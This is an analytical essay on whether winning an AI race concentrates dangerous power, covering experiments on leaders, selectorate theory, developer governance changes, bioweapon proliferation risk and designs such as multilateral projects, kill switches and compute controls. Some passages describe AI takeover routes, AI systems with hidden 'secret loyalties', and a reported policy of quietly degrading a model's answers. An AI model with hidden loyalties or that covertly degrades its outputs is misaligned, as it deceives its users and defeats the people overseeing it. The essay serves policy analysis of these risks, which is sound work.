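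Honesty has advantages as well. People often gain power because others trust them, and a company with a good reputation can attract staff and customers who would avoid its rivals. But outsiders can only reward an organisation for looking trustworthy, and appearances are least reliable when the work is hidden, as in a secret national project. Selection also continues inside the leading organisation, because a laboratory that seems likely to gain enormous power will attract people who want that power, and they will compete with the founders for the top jobs.

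### Experiments on power

Real leaders are poor evidence on whether power corrupts, because people inclined to abuse power may also be keener to seek it. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving people power at random. In the first of two experiments in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school became leaders and decided how much money they and their followers would receive.

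By default, a leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that each follower got 20 more, or gain 50 points by reducing the followers' combined points by 60. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some leaders could also gain 150 points by reducing the followers' combined points by 180. Each leader made one anonymous decision, knowing that the followers were in the same room.

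In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) used the same payments with a new group of students and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders in each study took extra money at their followers' expense. The first study's figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the second's are simple shares.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
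|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

The second study confirmed that leaders with more options chose more selfishly, but not that leaders with more followers did. Its leaders answered questions about moral dilemmas before they chose, which may have made them more careful. Giurge and colleagues also left out 14 leaders from very small sessions, who may have behaved better because they could work out who their followers were. With those leaders included, the effect of extra options disappeared too.

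Even the original result does not clearly show that power changed anyone's character. Leaders with a fourth option could take a bigger prize. In groups with three followers, the followers shared the 60-point loss, so each lost only 20 points, which a leader could more easily excuse. Still, the winner of an AI race could also take very large prizes, and most of the people it could hurt would be strangers.

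The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders over fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% said to take money from followers. The experimenters then gave 72 of the leaders more power in two steps, first by adding followers and then by adding the most selfish option. Among the leaders who had not approved of taking the money, 19% of those given more power never took it after their power began to grow, compared with 47% of those whose power stayed low over the same rounds.

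The leaders had also taken a personality test that measured honesty. Honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of greater power. If the same is true outside the laboratory, an actor's good record before it wins is weaker evidence of its later conduct than the trust premise requires.

The experiment also found that power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone, but that result needs more support. *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a study of a large group of young adults, found no link between testosterone in their hair and how much money they shared in a similar game, although it did not vary how much power they had.

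Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, gave one person in each group of four the power to punish the others for thirty rounds. In each round, members could keep their 20 tokens or put any number of them into a common pot, and each member received half of the pot's total. If everyone put in everything, each ended the round with 40 tokens, but if only the punisher held back and put in nothing, the punisher got 50 and the others 30. More than 80% of punishers at least once penalised someone who had contributed more than the punisher had. Once in thirty rounds is a low bar, but punishers who could wipe out the others' earnings also became more abusive over time than those with only enough power to deter cheating. Abuse by the most powerful punishers fell substantially when the others could see who had contributed what, even though they could do nothing about it.

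Research on power in general is less discouraging. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants, and found that briefly making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. The effect depended partly on whether anyone could see what they did.

Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that people with unaccountable power often use it for themselves when they stand to gain, but weak evidence that power makes kind people cruel. The participants were mostly students playing for modest sums, and none of them held power for years or had flatterers around them.

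### Rulers who need fewer people

A ruler's behaviour may depend less on character than on whose support the ruler needs. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed this idea as selectorate theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office, such as half the voters in a simple democracy or a few generals and party bosses in a dictatorship.

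Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend on keeping supporters loyal. With a coalition of 1,000 people, the leader can give each of them $1 million. With a coalition of 10 million, each would get $100, which buys little loyalty. A leader with the larger coalition does better by paying for things that benefit everyone, such as roads, schools and honest courts. In this theory, democratic leaders govern better because they need the support of too many people to bribe them all.

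Leopold II illustrates the idea because he ruled two countries at the same time. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament, and the country became richer and more democratic during his reign. The Congo was his personal property from 1885 to 1908. His agents there used hostages, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber, and the population fell by millions according to some estimates. Leopold's character was the same in both countries, though the comparison is not a clean test of the theory because racism and distance also help to explain the difference.

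The statistical evidence is disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues built their measure of coalition size partly from indicators of democracy, so it is hard to separate the effect of a large coalition from other effects of democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that many of the main results did not hold when they controlled better for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues replied with new tests in which coalition size still mattered for many outcomes. Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson later argued that the theory is a poor guide to differences between autocracies.

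AI could shrink the winning coalition far below anything in those data. Even the harshest dictators have needed soldiers, police, officials and workers, and these people sometimes refuse to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not attack the Russian parliament. A ruler whose AI systems could fight, watch the population, administer the country and produce its wealth would need almost nobody's cooperation.

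Selectorate theory doesn't predict what such a ruler would do, because it assumes that leaders spend money to stay in power, and this one would no longer have to. The ruler could build palaces or hospitals, so the outcome would depend on character after all, and on whether that character lasts when nobody else can influence it.

### Winning abroad and losing democracy at home

Katzke and Futerman apply this worry to the strategy of helping a democracy win. Supporters of that strategy expect superintelligence to defeat the armed forces of a great power. If so, whoever controls it would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country. The controller might be a single company, the head of the project or one part of the national security establishment. A coup would become much easier. Even if the country defeated an authoritarian rival, its own democracy would survive only if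 the few people in control were well-meaning and competent.

They think a race makes this more likely because the project would have to move quickly and in secret, without public debate about who should control it. They would want a superintelligence to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Designing such a system would take political and ethical work as well as engineering, and a race leaves little time for it. They also doubt that anything could effectively limit so much power. Without such limits, the best result might be what they call "enlightened despotism".

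One objection is that power over foreign armies does not always bring power at home. American presidents have been able to destroy any foreign capital since the 1950s, but they still lose elections and court cases. Nuclear weapons don't help them police Chicago or collect taxes. AI is different to the extent that it can replace the people who do those jobs. A system that could only find submarines would threaten the constitution much less than one that could also run the police and the tax office.

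Katzke and Futerman's argument would also hold for a weaker project. To dominate China, an American project would have to overcome nuclear weapons, a large economy and rival AI systems. American citizens have none of these to help them resist their own government. A project too weak to dominate China could therefore still be strong enough to end democracy at home.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both acknowledge this danger. But the elections and courts that make a democracy the safer choice would come under the most strain if the strategy fully succeeded.

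### Giving the power back

Some critics compare a single dominant AI project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. The Ring promises its bearer power over everyone else, but it corrupts even people who want to use it for good, so several of the wisest characters refuse it. The comparison can hold even if AI is not evil, because people behave decently partly because they need the help and good opinion of others with roughly equal power. Someone with overwhelming power no longer depends on others in this way, and the same can happen to a company or a government.

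On this view, something is wrong even if the winner behaves well. A slave with a kind master is still not free, because the master could stop being kind at any time. A winner would put the rest of the world in that position, possibly suddenly and without asking. People who make this comparison may still accept a single project, because it might be safer than several careless ones. But they want those who choose it to admit that they are taking away everyone else's freedom.

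A winner who planned to hold power only temporarily, as Amodei's entente strategy allows, would find it hard to step down if they believed the argument for winning. They would expect somebody to end up beyond challenge anyway, so stepping down would seem only to give someone worse a chance. They would also have enemies to fear and unfinished plans to protect, so each year they would have a respectable reason to delay.

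People have given up great power voluntarily. George Washington resigned his military command in 1783 and left the presidency in 1797, returning power to institutions he expected to restrain whoever came next. The winner of an AI race would first have to rebuild such institutions and make them strong enough to resist its own AI.

### Successors and mistakes

The people who won would eventually retire, die or lose an internal struggle. For most of the second century, Roman emperors adopted capable men as heirs, and the empire was unusually well governed by ancient standards. Marcus Aurelius then left it to his son Commodus, whose misrule ended with his murder and a civil war. Control of a company can change much faster. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened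 to leave, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Someone who helps a democracy win does not know who will govern it later. An advantage built under one president passes to the next, perhaps to someone its builders would never have trusted. Elections make this tolerable in ordinary times because the next government can undo much of what the last one did. They protect people much less if one government can use its AI to make sure it never loses another election.

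Good intentions do not make up for poor information. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government had people kill sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also ate insects, which multiplied and damaged the crops, adding to a famine that killed tens of millions. In the Soviet Union, the party chief of the Ryazan region promised in 1959 to triple its meat deliveries. He met the target by slaughtering breeding animals and dairy cows, and the region's farming collapsed the following year. Neither campaign was meant to cause hunger, but few people dared to warn that it would. The economist Amartya Sen argued that functioning democracies with a free press avoid famines because their governments hear bad news early and fear the voters.

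A superintelligent adviser might prevent mistakes of this kind. It would help less with mistakes of value, where the facts are clear but the ruler cares about the wrong things. It also wouldn't help if the ruler had chosen an AI that was eager to please.

### Promises under pressure

No AI developer has won yet, but competition has already tested some developers' promises. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. In March 2019 it set up a company, controlled by the non-profit, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. Any returns above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI explained that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff.

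In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. It said that investors providing so much money wanted ordinary shares. The non-profit would have kept a large stake but lost control. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the non-profit would remain in control. The change, completed in October 2025, gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and removed the cap on investors' profits.

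OpenAI probably could not have stayed at the frontier on donations, so its reasons were at least partly genuine. But the same reasons would apply to almost any developer in an expensive race, so such a developer was never likely to keep a promise to limit profit. The non-profit kept control partly because public officials, including attorneys general, had the power to object. A company that had won decisively would have little reason to listen to them.

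Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research. It promised instead to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

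That reasoning may be right, but it shows how the inevitability premise can undermine the trust premise. Anthropic asked for trust partly on the basis of its promise to stop in certain circumstances, then dropped the promise because others would not stop. Its voluntary delay to training in November is evidence for trusting it, but a company can drop a self-imposed restriction without anyone else's agreement.

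In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic kept another commitment despite pressure from the US Department of Defense, which wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Amodei said that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values and that current AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons. The Pentagon replied that it had no intention of doing either, and that the law, not the company selling a product, should decide how the armed forces use it. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

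The dispute was between two kinds of actor that supporters of the argument tend to favour, a democratic government and a safety-minded company. Each had reason to think the other should not have the final say. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide what American forces may do. But laws written before powerful AI may permit kinds of surveillance that were previously impossible, and a government that punishes a supplier for setting limits is unlikely to welcome an AI that refuses orders. The company could at least take the government to court, because the government still had to obey judges. If either side had been beyond challenge, the other could have relied only on its promises.

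### The case for benign concentration

A few writers on AI safety think most of this pessimism comes from applying history to a situation without precedent. They argue that past rulers did terrible things mainly because they were insecure, short of resources or badly informed. Kings who lost power often lost their lives and families too, so they had reason to crush possible rivals early. Russian nobles exploited their serfs most harshly when close to ruin themselves, and Leopold II brutalized the Congo to get rubber. These writers argue that someone with secure control of a superintelligence would have none of these problems, and could make everyone else rich while giving up very little.

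The psychological part of the argument is that the struggle for power corrupts people and secure power would improve them. If most people wish others slightly more good than harm, a little goodwill would be enough to produce a good world once generosity required almost no sacrifice. A secure ruler would also have centuries to reflect, with an extremely knowledgeable adviser, and would probably rather be remembered as a hero than as a villain. One defender puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 1% to 10%, mostly from a ruler who is sadistic or has no empathy, but stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Sharing control among a small cooperative group would reduce that danger, since one cruel member could not decide everything.

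Defenders of this position do not call it safe, and would prefer to delay superintelligence until people understand it better. They compare having one obedient superintelligence with having many, and fear that if there were many, somebody would use theirs to build a devastating weapon or seize control.

Some evidence supports the view that a trustworthy winner would stay trustworthy. Hoeft and Mill mention research in which people with a great deal of power became more responsible, including an experiment in which players stopped behaving selfishly once the other person was completely powerless. But in Hoeft and Mill's own results, more power led to more abuse. No experiment has tested decades of perfectly secure power, so both sides are extrapolating a long way.

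The economist Mancur Olson gave a more traditional reason to prefer secure rulers. A roving bandit takes everything, but a bandit who expects to stay takes only a share and protects his victims, because he profits when they prosper. In this account, security improves a ruler's behaviour only because the ruler lives off other people's work. An AI-backed ruler would not depend on that work, and so would lose nothing if those people became poor.

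A ruler who doesn't need people may also neglect or expel them. European settlers in North America mostly did not depend on the labour of the people already living there, and drove them off the land. A ruler with abundant resources might use a small share to support humanity, or might prefer to use everything for other projects. One with strong religious or political beliefs could impose them on everyone, believing it was for people's own good. Comfort doesn't reliably produce moral growth either, since people often change their minds because something has gone wrong or somebody has stood up to them. A ruler could also easily get praise and reassurance from the AI.

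The argument that a ruler would behave better once secure also depends on complete victory. A leader who still had to compete with China, or with rivals at home, would have the fears that drove earlier rulers to repression, and much better tools for it. If an AI lead can achieve at most dominance over part of the world, the argument does not apply to the most likely kind of winner.

### Binding the winner's AI

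Supporters of a single winner can try to depend less on the ruler staying trustworthy. If developers built good values into the AI and nobody could alter them, it would refuse to help with a coup or a massacre, whoever gave the order. It would not grow vain or greedy with age, and it would still refuse under a bad successor. This would address corruption, lost incentives and succession together, provided that developers can make an AI keep its values reliably. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

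It would also make the developers' mistakes permanent. An AI built in 1850 to uphold the American constitution faithfully would have helped return escaped slaves to their owners, because the constitution required it. Americans later changed that rule through a civil war and an amendment. An AI strong enough to prevent any rebellion would have prevented the war, and if nobody could alter its values, it would have ignored the amendment. Its designers could instead let it accept amendments made by a proper procedure. But then whoever gained control of the procedure would control the AI, and people would again have to trust that person or group.

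## The costs of dispersal and the arrangements between one winner and many

If nobody can count on a winner to stay trustworthy, the alternative is to disperse AI power so that nobody wins. Supporters of a single winner think this would be even more dangerous. Their best argument is based on what ordinary people could do with a very capable AI, so accepting it requires little trust in any government or company.

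### Great harm by small groups

Amodei argues that few people have had both the wish and the ability to kill a very large number of people. Someone able to make a biological weapon has usually spent years in training and has a career to lose. Exceptions include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and the American biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001. But even they could not make or obtain a contagious agent. Amodei fears that an AI able to guide an untrained person through the work step by step would make such attacks possible for people who want to carry them out but lack the skill.

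By mid-2025, Anthropic's own tests suggested that AI models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Other barriers are weaker than one might expect. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. He thinks the best objection is that few violent people would have the patience to spend months on a weapon that might infect them too. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as it becomes possible, but he expects the risk to add up over millions of people and several years.

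Suppose each person with access to powerful AI has an independent one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. With N people, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999999ᴺ.

| People with access | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The total risk depends on the number of people multiplied by the risk from each, so reducing either one helps. If a million people had access but safeguards stopped 99% of attempts, the ten-year risk would fall to about 10%. Safeguards on open-weight models offer little protection, because anyone who runs such a model can remove them. A small group is not automatically safe either. If five governments each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be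 about 40%. People also do not really act independently. One published method could make everybody more dangerous at once, while a small early attack might prompt governments to prevent larger ones.

The world could recover from most attacks, even terrible ones, but nobody could remove a winner that had turned bad. A higher chance of attack might therefore be worth accepting to avoid having a single winner, unless an attack could be bad enough to prevent recovery.

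### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines that possibility. In it, Bostrom compares inventions to balls that are drawn from an urn and cannot be put back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this first might ban research in nuclear physics, but students would guess the reason and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. In what he calls the optimistic scenario, the government might ban glass after the first cities were destroyed and enforce the ban with informers, police raids and constant surveillance.

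His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

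1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve shared problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If AI makes the hypothesis true, someone must be able to detect and stop forbidden uses everywhere, and wide dispersal would make that much harder. Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

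There is a case for restricting access even without a permanent black ball. A developer who withholds a model can publish it later, but nobody can recall it once its weights are public. Even where good defences exist, people need time to install them, and somebody has to withhold the model until they are in place. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only several months, so withholding the model would mean restraining followers as well as the leader.

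But a small group of states could enforce limits on proliferation without any of them ruling the others. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while they were rivals. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks biological weapons may be an exception because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The proliferation argument is therefore a strong reason for someone to have the power to enforce limits, but it supports a single winner only if the few states able to enforce them could not agree to do so.

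### Careless competitors and repressive blocs

Competition may also make developers careless. Anthropic runs extra software to block requests about biological weapons, which for some models accounts for close to 5% of the cost of serving customers. Amodei worries that companies will remove such protections to save money. 80,000 Hours accepts that a sole developer would not face this pressure, and that great-power war would no longer be a risk if one country held all the power. But it adds that the struggle to get there could make everyone more reckless. Regulation is a less drastic remedy than having a sole developer, because a law requiring every developer to run such protections would remove the advantage of leaving them out.

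Another objection is that dispersal among states may not help the people who live in them. Several autocratic blocs, none able to conquer the others, could each repress their own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. This counts strongly against any form of dispersal that gives AI power only to national governments. It is a weaker argument for a single winner, since people living under a repressive winner would have no other bloc to escape to.

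### The case for many capable actors

The writer Ramez Naam defends the opposite view in *Two AI futures to choose from*. In one future, which he calls Singleton, safety depends on a single very powerful AI whose makers were trustworthy and first. In the other, Plural, almost everyone has access to capable AI, and people are safer because they can check and protect one another. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the plural world. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the case for a singleton rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who support a singleton.

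Naam is right that the historical evidence about tyranny is much better than the evidence about runaway AI. But history is a poor guide to black balls, because a civilisation that had drawn one would not be around to study it. And none of the technologies he cites as having done more good than harm, such as the printing press and mobile phones, let one person kill millions. A reader replied that diversity is not good in itself, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

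In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts part of this objection. The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that do not give central authorities more power.

He imagines a dangerous virus appearing in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, people carry devices that can detect the virus, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from published instructions. The outbreak ends within two months, although only about 60% of people follow the advice to wear masks and stay at home if infected. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and cleaner air reduces that by 40%, to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that cut their transmission by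 60%, the average falls to 0.96 and the outbreak shrinks. Stopping it doesn't require finding out who released the virus or controlling what that person was able to learn.

Buterin concedes that free societies do badly when defence is hard. He expects such a world to go through a period of conflict and eventually be ruled by the strongest. Someone might also offer to protect everybody and then stay in charge permanently. Spreading powerful AI in a world that favours attackers could therefore lead back to a single winner.

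### Which facts about attack and defence matter

Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and the pluralists is about facts that people could investigate for each kind of attack.

| Question | Wide access is safer if | Restriction is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can each side act? | Defenders can fix a weakness before most attackers use it | An attack spreads by itself while defenders are still organising |
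| How general are the defences? | One measure, such as clean air, stops many attacks | Each new weapon needs its own defence |
| Who gets the capability first? | Defenders have time to prepare | Attackers get it at the same time |
| What else do attackers need? | Rare materials that suppliers can withhold | Common materials |

Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, because a disease spreads by itself while vaccination and treatment take organisation. In computer security, he has some hope that defenders can keep up or even get ahead. The Firefox developers are an encouraging example, since they fixed many bugs with early access to Mythos Preview and could send each repair to users over the internet. But a hospital with old equipment might need much longer to fix its systems than the few months before attackers had a comparable model.

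The pluralist case is weakest against a weapon for which there may be no defence. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. The bacteria could spread uncontrollably, because other organisms might be unable to break them down. The scientists thought somebody could plausibly create them within one to a few decades, and a very capable AI might shorten that time. One such weapon could do more harm than many successful defences against other weapons would prevent.

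The best degree of access therefore depends on the capability. A developer might reasonably give defenders a model that finds software flaws a year before publishing it, but never publish one that can design a contagious disease. But one general model may do both. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. The proposal leaves open whether developers can separate the dangerous capabilities from the useful ones.

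### Five arrangements

Many arrangements are possible between a single winner and unrestricted access. They differ in who controls the training of the best models, who can use those models, and who can stop misuse. The last column of the table shows what might keep a leader from abandoning the limits after it has pulled ahead.

| Arrangement | Who controls training | Who has access | Who can stop misuse | What might keep the limits in place |
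|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival projects on one democratic side | Several companies | Their customers | Companies and regulators | Rivals able to expose or replace the leader |
| Single national project | One government | Users it approves | That government | Courts and legislators, if officials still obey them |
| Multilateral project | A contractor working for several governments | Members and approved outsiders | Members acting together | Other members' votes, switches and supplies |
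| Shared access to the best models | Any of the above | Courts, legislatures and auditors as well | These bodies, if they have legal powers | Copies that the leader cannot switch off |
| Limits set in advance | Any of the above | Depends on the rule | Whoever enforces the rule | Controls already built into hardware or contracts |

These arrangements can be combined. For instance, a multilateral project could give courts access to its models, and rival companies could all be subject to the same limits, set in advance.

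### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares the first two arrangements on racing, security and the concentration of power. A single project would end competition between Western companies. It would also combine their computing power, which might extend the American lead over China and leave more time to pause later. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing might be politically harder even with a longer lead.

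The effect on security is unclear too. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them. It would also be a more attractive target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought thinks the US government could either provide strong security for several companies or require them to have it.

The effect on power is clearer. Competing projects employ people with the skill to recognise a rival's abuses and a reason to expose them. They also have to sell good models to keep up, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project would not have to do this, and it would be much closer to the government. A secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users but really serves a particular person or group, might also be easier to hide in a single project.

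The project's designers could try to reproduce the benefits of competition. For example, the project could train the basic models and test their safety, then let private companies adapt them and sell access. But Forethought points out that such checks would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so they would be easier to reverse. Forethought has seen no design robust enough to prevent a very powerful project from ignoring them.

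Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It calls the analysis a rough research note and thinks nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. The conclusion also depends partly on its authors' view that disaster from AI escaping human control is less than 10% likely, and someone who thinks the risk is higher may care more about ending competition. Forethought considers the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement more important than the number of projects. It suggests, for example, that several projects could continue but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

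Having several competing AI projects does little to protect the public unless they remain close in capability. If one company pulled far ahead in an intelligence explosion, its rivals might no longer be able to tell what its systems were doing, and customers would have no comparable alternative.

### A project run by several governments

A multilateral project would give foreign governments some control over the leader. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if a very large intelligence explosion turned the first AGI project into a de facto world government. Its author argues that if this is a serious possibility, a coalition of democracies should run the project under a temporary agreement. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

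The author thinks including every country would add much less than moving from one ruler to a coalition. Going from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to the world's 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison understates how much it matters to exclude most of humanity. A better argument for the coalition is that the United States would probably refuse to join a truly global democracy and might build AGI alone instead. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought judges the coalition more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict.

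Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a detailed design based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would promise not to train very large models outside the project without its permission.

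The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone, and other countries could pass nothing without it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The other eight founders would hold 15% of the votes between them, bringing the founders' total to 67%, just over the two-thirds required.

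Companies could buy some of the remaining 23% of the shares that are for sale, but their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share of the vote would rise to 52 ÷ 77, or about 68%, enough for the United States to win a two-thirds vote alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the draft treaty text omits.

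Besides votes, the plan would give all the founders' leaders access to kill switches for the datacentres, half of which would be outside the United States. The project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part. Secret sharing, a standard technique, can ensure that no one can reconstruct the whole without a chosen number of the parts. In contrast, each country in Amodei's coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs, so America's allies would have no comparable way to stop the United States.

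These physical controls are the plan's best protection against a leader that changes its mind, but they have weaknesses. A running model needs its weights in usable form, so a government that seized an operating datacentre might be able to copy them. It might also disable the kill switches on its own territory. Allies could respond by withholding chips or chipmaking machines, as long as the leader still needed them. Forethought adds that the US government might reject the switches, and suggests letting each founder own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only its own.

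The author also worries about bureaucracy and thinks well-regulated private companies might concentrate power less. The draft treaty would be temporary, and a permanent one would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. This keeps today's negotiators from setting the rules permanently, but if the project had become dominant by then, its members would be negotiating only with each other.

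### Access for courts, legislatures and auditors

80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI capabilities with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors, when wide access is too dangerous. A court could then use AI to examine a government's claims, and auditors could search a new model for secret loyalties. Amodei similarly argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case.

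This arrangement adds very few potential attackers to the calculation above and makes it harder for the leader to act unobserved. But if a court can use the model only through the leader's own computers, the leader can cut off the court's access or give it a weaker version.

This is a realistic worry. Konwinski reports that Anthropic had a policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers when users seemed to be training a competing AI, and dropped it after researchers complained. The policy had a commercial purpose, but a government or company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could use the same method. Konwinski compares AI safety to medicine and aviation, which improved because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. His proposed research commons would help train people who could do this for AI without working for the leader.

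A copy of the model on the court's own computers would be harder to take away, but it would still go out of date, which could happen within months in an intelligence explosion. Better tools also help only if the body using them has legal powers and officials obey its rulings.

### Limits set before a lead is won

A leader can accept limits most easily while it still fears losing. *All Watched Over* argues that distributing power has to be part of how people build AI from the beginning. It compares the hope of reaching a decentralised future through centralised means to violent revolutions that end in authoritarian rule.

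One of Forethought's proposals would cap the size of a lead by requiring the leading project to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. At the recent pace of one doubling about every four months, a tenfold gap takes about 13 months to develop, which is longer than most measured lags, so the rule would have very little effect on a leader now. If effective compute doubled every month, the same gap would take little more than three months, and the rule would matter a great deal.

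However, the leader would have the strongest reason to break the rule just as the rule began to matter. Outside inspectors would need to know how capable its unreleased models were, and a government would have to be willing to enforce the sale. Each sale would also create another copy that could be stolen. Rivals with few chips could not make full use of what they bought.

Buterin would start with legal liability for the harm AI causes. He suggests also holding liable the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, so that they have more reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large-scale AI chips would run only with weekly approval from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The approval would apply to every chip at once, so no one could stop a rival's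 chips and keep their own running.

To escape this control, a leader would have to alter its existing chips or make new ones without the control, because changing the law would not remove it. Either step would give others some warning. But any one of the three bodies could stop most advanced AI worldwide, so the people running it would hold enormous power and come under pressure from every government.

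Forethought's series also describes a convention that would begin when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties. It would lose a month of its lead over any rival that carried on. Little in the plan would hold the United States to its promise at that point, and Forethought is unsure that enforcement would work.

Amodei wants democracies to lead in AI, with checks on whoever holds that lead. The government could block the release of a dangerous model, but only for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the others. Safeguards would protect companies from political favouritism. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. Abroad, courts and legislators would oversee them alongside commanders, perhaps with an "off switch"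 controlled by judges or a legal review panel. He would also stop the government from buying people's personal data for mass analysis.

He wants companies to be regulated and to have more separation of power than most businesses do. His example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. He has also suggested that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

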